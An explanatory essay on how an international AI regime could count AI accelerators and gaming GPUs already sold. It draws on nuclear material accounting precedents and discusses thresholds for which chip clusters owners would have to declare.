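# Accounting for the AI chips and gaming GPUs already in the world

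## Why an exclusive AI regime would have to count chips already sold

An exclusive AI regime would allow only a sanctioned project to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. No such regime exists. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged even a sweeping US-China agreement to slow AI unlikely, and saw an opening only for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. Several groups have still published designs for regimes of this general kind, and all of them face the same practical problem early on. Companies, universities and smugglers already hold millions of the chips that frontier AI needs, and nobody has published a complete list of who has them and where.

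The most literal exclusive regime would be a single international project that builds frontier AI for many countries so that they need not race each other. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how a centralized project might be organized, with one division to follow rivals' progress and another to develop ways to verify international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that forbids large training runs altogether, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *AI 2040*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal it calls Plan A, in which the United States and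 China let dozens of companies advance slowly and in full view of one another.

MIRI's draft has no sanctioned project and Plan A has many, so neither is strictly exclusive. They belong here because both forbid frontier development where inspectors can't see it. That ban has to cover every chip that could be used to break it, including chips bought before anyone signed the agreement.

The first reason the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives for targeting chips is that computing power is necessary for AI, and developers are set to rely on it more as their systems take on more abilities. The paper describes two ways to use that dependence, controlling where the hardware goes and building controls into it. Built-in controls come mostly too late for chips already in use. A manufacturer could offer new control software for old chips, but Scher and colleagues point out that an owner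 can decline to install it.

### The chips and the units

Training a modern AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for that arithmetic. *AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's research center CSET, defines such chips as fast and efficient at AI calculations but slow and inefficient at others. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend are all accelerators. They are normally installed in data centers.

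A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives the time one chip would need, which shows why frontier training takes so many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100 performs at most 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format, and real training runs fall well short of that maximum. Assuming half the maximum, one H100 would need about 256 years, and ten thousand would need a little over nine days if they shared the work perfectly.

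Each chip in a training cluster handles part of the data or part of the model, and the chips have to exchange results constantly before any of them can continue, so the cluster needs very fast links between its machines. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites an estimate that using more chips accounts for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, longer training runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent.

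A consumer GPU is a graphics card sold for games or workstations. It draws images with the same sort of parallel arithmetic that AI programs use, so it can run them too. (Nvidia's accelerators descend from graphics chips and are still called GPUs.) It generally has less memory than an accelerator and lacks the fast links that let thousands of chips work as one machine. For anyone counting chips, these engineering differences matter less than the fact that people buy consumer GPUs in ordinary shops and install them at home. Scher and colleagues concede that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. In their draft, they therefore consider a cluster's total computing power and whether its owner could configure it for AI.

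The usual unit for adding up such different hardware is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing power of a single H100. The conversion divides a chip's top speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The reference table in *Hardware Assumptions and Units* lists Nvidia's older A100 at 312 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and the H100 at 989 trillion. The ratio is about 0.32, so 100,000 A100s come to roughly 32,000 H100e. Newer chips count for more than one H100e each. In *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e.

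A chip can store each number in more or fewer bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. Scher and colleagues define the unit in 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI defines it in 8-bit. The choice usually makes little difference, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed of both chips being compared. But mixing the two formats distorts the count. Dividing the A100's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second would give 0.16, and the count would then miss half of the world's A100 capacity even if no chips were hidden. The unit also measures only speed on paper, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for what a chip achieves in practice.

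### Following new chips, finding old ones

New chips are easier to account for than those already sold, because very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this concentration. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that accelerators need. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced production. Inspectors at these companies' sites could register each chip at fabrication and follow it through testing and packaging to the data center that installs it. If that failed, governments could halt production.

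Chips made before the regime begins offer no such starting point. For a chip sold three years ago, an inspectorate would have only the seller's records, which may name a server maker or distributor rather than whoever runs the chip now. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* observed in 2024 that export officials, who already had a legal interest in knowing where the chips they regulate are, had no accurate and reliable way to find out.

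One argument against counting chips already sold is that they will soon be too small a share of the world's computing power to matter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, totaling two million H100e. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, the whole stock would grow at about the same rate, and today's chips would make up 40 percent of the world's computing power in a year and 16 percent in two.

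Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster big enough for a forbidden training run stays big enough however many chips TSMC makes afterwards. This seems right for a treaty like theirs, which aims to prevent even one violation. Plan A uses a different standard. In a summary of an interview about it, Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects. On that view, a regime can tolerate some missing chips as long as the sanctioned developers stay well ahead.

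An exclusive regime with a working project of its own would start out closer to Plan A. But if the sanctioned project found something alarming in its newest system and stopped for two years, the hidden cluster would keep running, the project's lead would shrink, and the absolute number of missing chips would matter again. A regime that wants to be able to pause therefore needs the stricter count.

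Scher and colleagues think voluntary submission would fail even among willing participants, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. The count would therefore have to satisfy each government even though it expects the other to cheat.

### Where the old stock fits in the enforcement problem

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the enforcement of any such agreement into three sub-problems:

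- preventing escape from the control regime, so that no monitored facility does forbidden work;
- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, so that all new chips above the agreement's threshold go to monitored facilities;
- detecting hidden capacity, so that existing chips above the threshold come to light and enter monitored facilities too.

The existing stock falls mainly under the problem of detecting hidden capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most of it to be declared when countries join, after which the task is to keep those chips from doing forbidden work. The inspectorate has to find whatever the owners do not declare. If it also controls new production, it has to do this only once, since nobody can add to the hidden supply afterwards.

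Even a one-time count requires a way to tell when it is complete. An inspectorate that searches for undeclared chips and finds none has learned little unless it knows how many should exist. It therefore needs an initial inventory of all chips, their owners and their locations, and an independent figure for the total to check the inventory against.

Opinions differ widely on how hard it would be to find the chips already sold. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's scenario, calls controlling new chips easy and finding existing ones "only slightly harder", because most are in giant data centers and the rest can be traced through customer records. The project itself estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude nearly the opposite, that detecting hidden capacity is the first sub-problem to break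 down as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They also find that the eight proposals they compare give more attention to preventing escape than to this problem.

The two assessments are partly compatible. The essay is about the bulk of the stock, and a data center that draws as much electricity as a city is hard to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss the remainder, which somebody could spread across ordinary-looking buildings. Whether "slightly harder" is fair depends on how much a violator could do with that remainder, which can't be determined from an average over the whole stock.

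### Five groups of chips

The existing stock is easier to think about if one sorts it by the records an inspectorate could start from.

1. Accelerators with known owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. "Known" needs some care. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains, the researchers worked out these holdings from analysts' estimates, financial disclosures, capital spending and studies of large data centers. The result is a total for each company, with no serial numbers or street addresses.

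2. Accelerators with unclear owners. A significant minority of computing power falls under "Other" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*: customers outside the largest cloud companies, the frontier developers and China. Koopmanschap and Barten put the figure at 3.36 million of the 20.2 million chips they count worldwide (the numbers appear to be Epoch AI's H100-equivalents to the end of 2025). Some of these belong to smaller companies that anyone could name. Others have no known owner.

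3. Chips made outside foreign sales records. Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the main example. When a country makes chips for its own use, no foreign seller's accounts or customs forms cover them, and an outsider has to estimate production by other means. Epoch AI reckons that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself.

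4. Diverted chips, which went to a buyer or place other than the one on record. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips likely still reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

5. Consumer GPUs. Sellers keep retail records at best, and the cards change hands second-hand. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis and expect that hardware progress and training methods which tolerate slow connections will make them matter more.

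A diverted chip usually has a respectable buyer on paper, so sales records may list it under a known owner in one country while it runs in another. An inspectorate that added up the groups without checking for this would count the chip twice, or once in the wrong place.

Any such inventory has to be judged both on how complete the count can be and on how much could be missing, because a nearly complete count can still miss a large number of chips. Finding 99 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents would be remarkable, but it would leave 200,000 uncounted. Someone who managed to link those together and run them at half their top speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about eleven hours.

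## How nuclear material is accounted for, and what carries over to chips

The closest precedent for a worldwide count of chips is the accounting of plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), the two materials that states use to make nuclear weapons. Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons. HEU is uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that the world had about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium and 1,240 tonnes of HEU at the beginning of 2025. Eight kilograms of plutonium may be enough for a bomb, so an account that covered 99.9 percent of the world's separated plutonium could still miss enough for about 70 bombs. Small percentage gaps would be the same kind of problem in a count of chips.

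### From declaration to balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material accounts of states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state gives the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material the agreement covers and describes the design of each facility that handles it. The IAEA uses the designs to divide facilities into material balance areas, with boundaries where the operator can measure whatever goes in or out. The operator also periodically takes a physical inventory of each area. Inspectors examine the records and take their own measurements.

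For the period between two physical inventories, the account of an area comes down to one equation:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

Additions include deliveries and new production, and removals include shipments and waste. The result would be zero if every measurement were perfect and no material went missing. It rarely is, because much nuclear material moves through a plant as powder, liquid or scrap, and repeated measurements of the same batch don't always agree.

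The table covers a hypothetical plant that processes plutonium. The standard deviation in its last column is the usual measure of how far a reading tends to be from the true value.

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 | 1.0 |
| Additions | 600 | 1.5 |
| Removals | 590 | 1.5 |
| Closing stock | 407 | 1.0 |

The material unaccounted for is 400 + 600 − 590 − 407 = 3 kg. To judge whether that is a lot, the inspectors combine the four measurement errors. If the errors are independent, their squares add up, so the standard deviation of the whole balance is √(1.0² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 1.0²), or about 2.5 kg. Measurement error alone would then produce an apparent loss of 3 kg or more about one time in eight, which is too often to justify accusing the operator of anything.

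The IAEA defines the size of loss it is trying to catch with a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for waste in manufacturing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for HEU. Suppose the inspectors of the invented plant investigate whenever the apparent loss exceeds two standard deviations, about 5.1 kg. If errors are normally distributed, they would investigate in roughly one period out of 44 when nothing was missing, and would notice a true loss of 8 kg about 87 percent of the time.

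If the plant were ten times larger and the percentage errors stayed the same, the standard deviation would grow to 25 kg, but 8 kg would still be enough for a bomb. With the same rule, the inspectors would notice the loss of a significant quantity only about 5 percent of the time, hardly more often than they would raise a false alarm. A dishonest operator can exploit this by taking small amounts of material at a time, so that measurement error hides the losses. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). Better instruments help, and so do seals and cameras, which don't depend on weighing anything.

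The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming that the necessary factories exist and the other components are ready. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU that is already metal, one to three weeks for oxides and similar compounds, one to three months for material still inside irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent enrichment. An inspector who visits a store of plutonium metal once a year could therefore discover a diversion long after the state had finished the bomb. For this reason, the inspection goal for a facility covers timeliness as well as quantity, and inspectors make interim checks between full inventories.

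### Correctness and completeness

These checks test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where the state said it would be. A declaration also has to be complete, with nothing left out. The balance equation can't establish completeness by itself, because a secret plant with its own secret supply of uranium wouldn't change any of the four entries, and the accounts of the declared facilities would still balance.

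For its first decades the IAEA concentrated on checking that states' declarations were correct. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and how Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Inspectors could in theory demand a special inspection elsewhere, but governments considered that appropriate only when the IAEA already had credible evidence of a violation, which is hard to get without inspecting. After Iraq, the agency developed the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives it more information and wider access in the states that accept it.

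The IAEA's conclusions about a country still depend on this distinction. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in one year early this decade, the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For 105 others, it drew that conclusion only about declared material.

Nuclear-weapon states get something much weaker than either. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's conclusions for China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States covered only selected facilities. These countries own nearly all the HEU. By IPFM's figures, international safeguards cover about 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of HEU, with about 4 tonnes in states without nuclear weapons and 3.8 in France. A larger share of plutonium, 165 of 570 tonnes, is under safeguards or some other monitoring. An exclusive AI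 regime could not copy this arrangement, because it would most need to count the chips in the countries that have the most.

### Stocks older than their accounts

The United States started late when it tried to reconstruct its own plutonium production from records that began in 1944, just as an inspectorate for chips already sold would.

The U.S. Department of Energy published its account of the government's plutonium in 1996, and its later report *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reprints that account beside an update. Up to September 1994, the government had produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes. It had used up, thrown away or transferred 9.2 tonnes, and a small adjustment for classified transactions and rounding added 0.1. That should have left 102.3 tonnes, but the actual inventory was 99.5. The gap of 2.8 tonnes, which American accountants call an inventory difference,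 was 2.5 percent of everything acquired, or 350 significant quantities.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 history, attributes the gap mainly to poor measurement, spills, residues inside equipment and clerical errors. About 68 percent of it arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were worse, and the sites that handled the most plutonium had the largest differences. This is what one would expect from measurement error. (A careful thief would also prefer a busy site with bad instruments, and the department says that it investigated every difference because theft was possible.)

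Later evidence at least partly supports the innocent explanation. Contractors cleaning out old buildings at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Hanford in Washington State recovered 0.4 tonnes of plutonium, which reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes. Researchers also re-examined the waste that Rocky Flats had sent to Idaho between 1954 and 1970, and raised the estimate of its plutonium content from 332 kg to 1,101 kg. The U.S. Department of Energy expects this correction to explain most of the plutonium still unaccounted for at Rocky Flats.

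*Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex*, an Institute for Policy Studies paper, estimates that American weapons sites discarded about 12.7 tonnes of plutonium up to 2009. The official balance for that year lists 7.8 tonnes. Using the higher figure in the official balance, with no other changes, turns an apparent loss of 2.4 tonnes into an apparent gain of 2.5. Either the outside estimate, which is preliminary, is too high, or another entry in the balance, such as the amount produced, is also wrong.

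The equivalent history for uranium is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2001), which covers 1945 to September 1996. The department started with the 864.4 tonnes of uranium-235 acquired in HEU, subtracted the removals and arrived at 620.3 tonnes, exactly the amount in the actual inventory. The match is no evidence that nothing is missing, because the removals include an inventory difference of 3.2 tonnes, which is uranium-235 the department could not find. That difference is 0.4 percent of acquisitions, a much smaller share than for plutonium, but it still amounts to 128 significant quantities.

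When the department calculated the balance for total uranium instead of uranium-235, the amount in storage was 9.6 tonnes more than its records accounted for. The department blames missing records of blending at one plant before 1976.

Some of the other problems came from errors in reported figures, not faulty instruments. The U.S. Department of Energy had to raise its earlier figure for total HEU production from 994 to 1,045.4 tonnes. For one Oak Ridge site, it had published an apparent gain of 43 kg of uranium-235 as the total for all years, when that figure covered only 1987. The correct total was an apparent loss of 113 kg. Adding up the sites also hides discrepancies, because gains at one site cancel losses at another. The department lists an apparent loss of 1,017 kg at its Y-12 plant in Tennessee and an apparent gain of 422 kg at Savannah River in South Carolina. About half of the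 3.2 tonnes arose at commercial sites, including 134 kg at the chipmaker Texas Instruments.

South Africa is a better model for an inspectorate than either American case, because outsiders did the reconstruction rather than the owner. The country signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement in September 1991, after its pilot enrichment plant had made HEU without inspection for more than a decade. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) describes how a team of inspectors then tried to establish whether the country's initial report was complete.

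They calculated a uranium-235 balance for the plant and found an apparent discrepancy. The plant's managers had measured the enriched product carefully, but they had no formal program for measuring the leftover depleted uranium, which they considered nearly worthless even though it was a major part of the balance. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview from the American national laboratory PNNL, an analyst who worked on the problem recalls that this made a proper balance impossible.

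The analyst instead estimated how much HEU the plant could have made. South Africa had kept detailed operating records since the mid-1970s, although safeguards agreements require only five years of them. The analyst used these to reconstruct about fifteen years of the plant's history, allowed for losses and arrived at a plausible total, without knowing how much South Africa had declared. The inspectors could also compare the records with data on the plant's electricity consumption from 1980 onward. Shipping documents would have been another useful check, but South Africa withheld them to keep the names of its foreign uranium suppliers secret.

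In September 1992 the IAEA reported no evidence that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. Inspectors also visited a military site in the Kalahari Desert that year and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Six months after that report, as von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recount, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. The inspectors then examined many thousands more operating records, and in 1993 the IAEA concluded that the enrichment plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with the uranium fed into it. Belfer Center's *Verifying Dismantlement South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced also matched the declaration. The inspectors seem to have been right about the quantity in 1992 without knowing about the bombs. The analyst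 in the PNNL interview doubts that they would have had any chance without the cooperation of the people who had run the plant.

Nobody has had such cooperation from Russia. It stopped making HEU for weapons before 1989, and IPFM's *Countries: Russia* puts its stock at 680 tonnes at the start of 2024, without giving a margin of error. An older volume, IPFM's *Global Fissile Material*, put the world total at 1,380 tonnes at the end of 2012, plus or minus 125, and attributed the large uncertainty to Russia. The volume implies that a simple bomb takes 25 kg, so 125 tonnes is enough for 5,000 bombs. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019) gives a narrower range of 617 to 680 tonnes for Russia, but notes that Russia does not declare its HEU. Outsiders know that 500 tonnes left the stock, because Russia diluted it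 and sold it to the United States, but they don't know how much there was to begin with.

If most of the 125 tonnes of uncertainty concerns Russia, outsiders were unsure of nearly a fifth of its HEU, while the United States could not explain 0.4 percent of the HEU it had acquired. Most of this difference comes from access to records rather than better instruments, and the same would be true for chips.

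### What carries over to chips

Suppose a data center starts the year with 10,000 accelerators, receives 2,000, sends away 500 and has 11,460 at the end. The same equation gives 40 missing chips. Inspectors count chips instead of weighing them, so no one has to work out a standard deviation. If the records include serial numbers, the inspectors also know which 40 are missing. In other respects, chips compare less favorably with nuclear material. The table draws partly on Baker's list of similarities and differences.

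| Property | Nuclear material | AI chips | Which is easier to account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Often powder, liquid or scrap | Separate items with serial numbers | Chips |
| Losses in ordinary use | Some sticks to equipment or leaves with waste | A chip fails or goes to scrap whole | Chips, if someone checks the scrap |
| New supply | Many mines and processing plants | A few very large factories | Chips, once a regime controls the factories |
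| Physical traces | Radiation and stray particles | Heat and electricity use like any computer's | Nuclear material |
| Holders | Governments and a limited number of firms | Thousands of private owners | Nuclear material |
| Ordinary uses | Mostly power, propulsion and research | Computing in every industry | Nuclear material |
| Change over time | A kilogram stays about as dangerous | Newer chips do more, so a violator needs fewer | Nuclear material |

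Several of the tricks the IAEA watches for would work with chips. An operator can overstate removals, which for chips would mean reporting working accelerators as scrap. It can also borrow items from another site for an inspection, or replace real items with dummies. Records of removals can also be wrong when everyone is honest, as the American waste records were, because people pay little attention to things they are throwing away. An inspectorate that accepted every claim of destruction would therefore add an error of unknown size to its count.

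The need for timely detection also carries over to chips. Ten thousand H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about nine days, roughly the time the IAEA allows for turning plutonium metal into bomb parts. The IAEA assumes that the bomb factory already exists, and an equally cautious chip inspectorate would have to assume that a violator already has a data center with enough power and fast connections. An annual inventory would then come much too late to stop the training run. The inspectorate would also need its own goal quantity, the smallest missing amount worth detecting, and would have to keep revising it as chips and training methods improved.

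Chips are arguably easier to account for than uranium, first because they can be counted exactly. At a large plutonium plant, a loss of 8 kg can stay within the measurement error forever, whereas a count would show that forty chips were missing, and somebody was the last person responsible for them. Second, nobody can make advanced chips in a secret workshop, but a country with uranium ore and a secret enrichment plant can produce material that was never in any account. Baker thinks inspectors could adapt nuclear accounting to chips with at least three layers of defense against cheating. By Baker's rough calculations, inspections would cost about the same as, or less than, what states already accept for nuclear safeguards.

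These advantages belong mostly to new chips. When nobody can connect an older chip's serial number to its present owner, the problem is missing or mistaken records, like the blending data and the misread total at Oak Ridge, and precise counting does not fix it. Baker's optimism also applies only to large-scale training in data centers, on chips with built-in verification mechanisms, and the cost estimate assumes that ordinary commercial chips offer no loophole. Most existing chips do not meet these conditions. Still, the factories' output records could give an inspectorate an independent figure for how many chips there should be, which outsiders lack for Russian uranium.

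The argument that chips are harder to account for than nuclear material rests on completeness, meaning whether everything that exists has been declared. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A rack of accelerators gives off heat and draws power, but so does any other rack of computers. There are also far more chip owners than handlers of highly enriched uranium, and most of these owners have no reason to think they hold anything dangerous.

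However, nuclear inspectors have seldom found secret sites by their own measurements alone. Baker concludes that the IAEA gets its leads mainly from national intelligence agencies, which use satellites and spies, and perhaps from whistleblowers. Those sources could also work for chips. Baker adds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. That record is encouraging but limited, because it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violation and would omit any that nobody detected.

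If the regime requires owners to declare their chips, an inspector who finds 5,000 undeclared accelerators in a warehouse does not have to prove what they were computing, even though such chips have ordinary uses. Similarly, the IAEA does not have to find a bomb in an undeclared enrichment plant. Finding a reason to inspect the warehouse is harder, because so many similar buildings contain computers doing lawful work.

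## Deciding which chips to count

An inspectorate can call a chip undeclared only if a rule required its owner to declare it, so it must first write that rule. The rule depends on two numbers. The goal quantity is the smallest missing amount that the accounting must be able to detect, as 8 kg is for plutonium. The declaration line is the size above which a set of chips counts as a covered cluster that its owner must report. The declaration line should be lower than the goal quantity, because somebody could combine several sets that each fall just below the line.

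### From a training run to a number of chips

The IAEA's significant quantity starts from the material in one bomb. A goal quantity for chips can start from the smallest training run that the regime must prevent:

*chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)*

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 990 trillion FLOP per second completes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At that rate, a one-year run of 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took, needs about 80 chips, and one of 10^26 FLOP needs about 8,000. Finishing either run in less than a year would take more chips.

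| Time allowed | H100s for 10^24 FLOP | H100s for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 40 | 4,000 |
| One year | 80 | 8,000 |
| Three months | 320 | 32,000 |
| One month | 960 | 96,000 |

The time allowed depends partly on how quickly the inspectorate can find a hidden cluster. If it could be sure of finding any such cluster within three months, a violator would need 320 chips to finish the smaller run in time, and the goal quantity could be four times as high as if the search took a year.

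The other inputs are guesses about the violator. Scher and colleagues assume the violator uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and gets half of peak performance, which they call realistic but optimistic. On those assumptions, 32 H100s could complete 10^24 FLOP in a year. The formula leaves out experiments and failed runs. These would raise the number of chips needed, though someone copying a published method might have few of either.

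The formula covers only training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on just a few. If the danger is that somebody steals a finished model and uses it, the goal quantity drops to those few chips. Barnett considers controlling such small numbers of chips substantially harder than restricting training, and concludes that governments should stop anyone from training such models. An exclusive regime can't fully follow this advice if its sanctioned project is supposed to build them, so it would have to rely heavily on the project's security.

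### How algorithmic progress lowers the number

Better training methods and data keep reducing the computing power needed to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *g* each year, the goal quantity after *n* years is today's number divided by *g*ⁿ.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a factor of about 6 for modern models. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is about 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The highest estimate is 60, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

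The table applies these factors to a run that takes 8,000 H100s for a year today.

| Yearly factor | Chips needed after one year | After two years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| 2.7 | 3,000 | 1,100 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1,300 | 220 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 800 | 80 | 2.7 |
| 60 | 130 | 2 | 1.5 |

MIRI gets the factor of 60 by taking each level of ability on a benchmark index, finding the models that set a new low for the computing power needed to reach it, and fitting a line to the decline. It then averages the lines using subjective weights. This is roughly the decline that matters to an inspectorate, since a violator may only need to match what others have already built. But Epoch AI warns that each such line is based on a handful of models, and that some imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. The factor of 60 is better treated as a bad case to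 plan for than as a forecast.

Small clusters may also gain less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help large runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23. We can still only guess whether a violator's run of 10^24 FLOP would benefit much less than a frontier run of 10^26.

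If better data explains much of the progress, as Ho believes, an exclusive regime has a further problem, because outsiders could benefit from the sanctioned project's work just by using its products. They could get good data through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Scher and colleagues would ban most research on more efficient training so that the requirement stops falling. A sanctioned project would presumably continue that research, and any leaked method would lower the goal quantity for everyone else.

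### The thresholds in published proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they compared set numerical thresholds: the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre. The last two set their hardware limits in FLOP per second, which the table converts to H100e using the H100's 16-bit speed.

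| Proposal | Forbids training above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach that in a year | Monitors or licenses hardware above (H100e) | Forbids speeds above (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 80 | 16 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 800 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 80,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

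Aguirre's upper speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second applies to running an AI system, so it isn't strictly a limit on owning chips. The same figure appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, explains that the order's reporting rules applied to single data centers with that capacity and 100-gigabit networking. A cluster just below that capacity could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

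The training limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody can show which is right. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system would take. MIRI compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, when the right decision is to brake. It therefore sets its limit below the computing power used to train existing models that it doesn't yet consider dangerous. It also expects one or two more years of algorithmic progress before any treaty takes effect. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, by MIRI's estimate, so many organizations could afford to break the rule.

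### What a low line costs and a high line misses

A high declaration line would cover most of the world's AI computing power. In their summary of the Plan A interview, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of it is in large data centers whose owners could declare them. The remaining 1 percent, about 200,000 H100e, is still 25 times the 8,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the line were at 10,000 H100e, the owners of smaller sets of chips would not have to declare them.

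Lowering the threshold brings in far more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Most of these presumably contain ordinary computers, but someone would have to confirm that. Small sites are also harder to find, and their owners are less likely to employ anyone who knows the rules.

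Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100e as a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many and nobody would exceed the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues thought this threshold would be hard to enforce and lower ones increasingly infeasible, though they said it might later need to be cut to 8. MIRI concedes elsewhere that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

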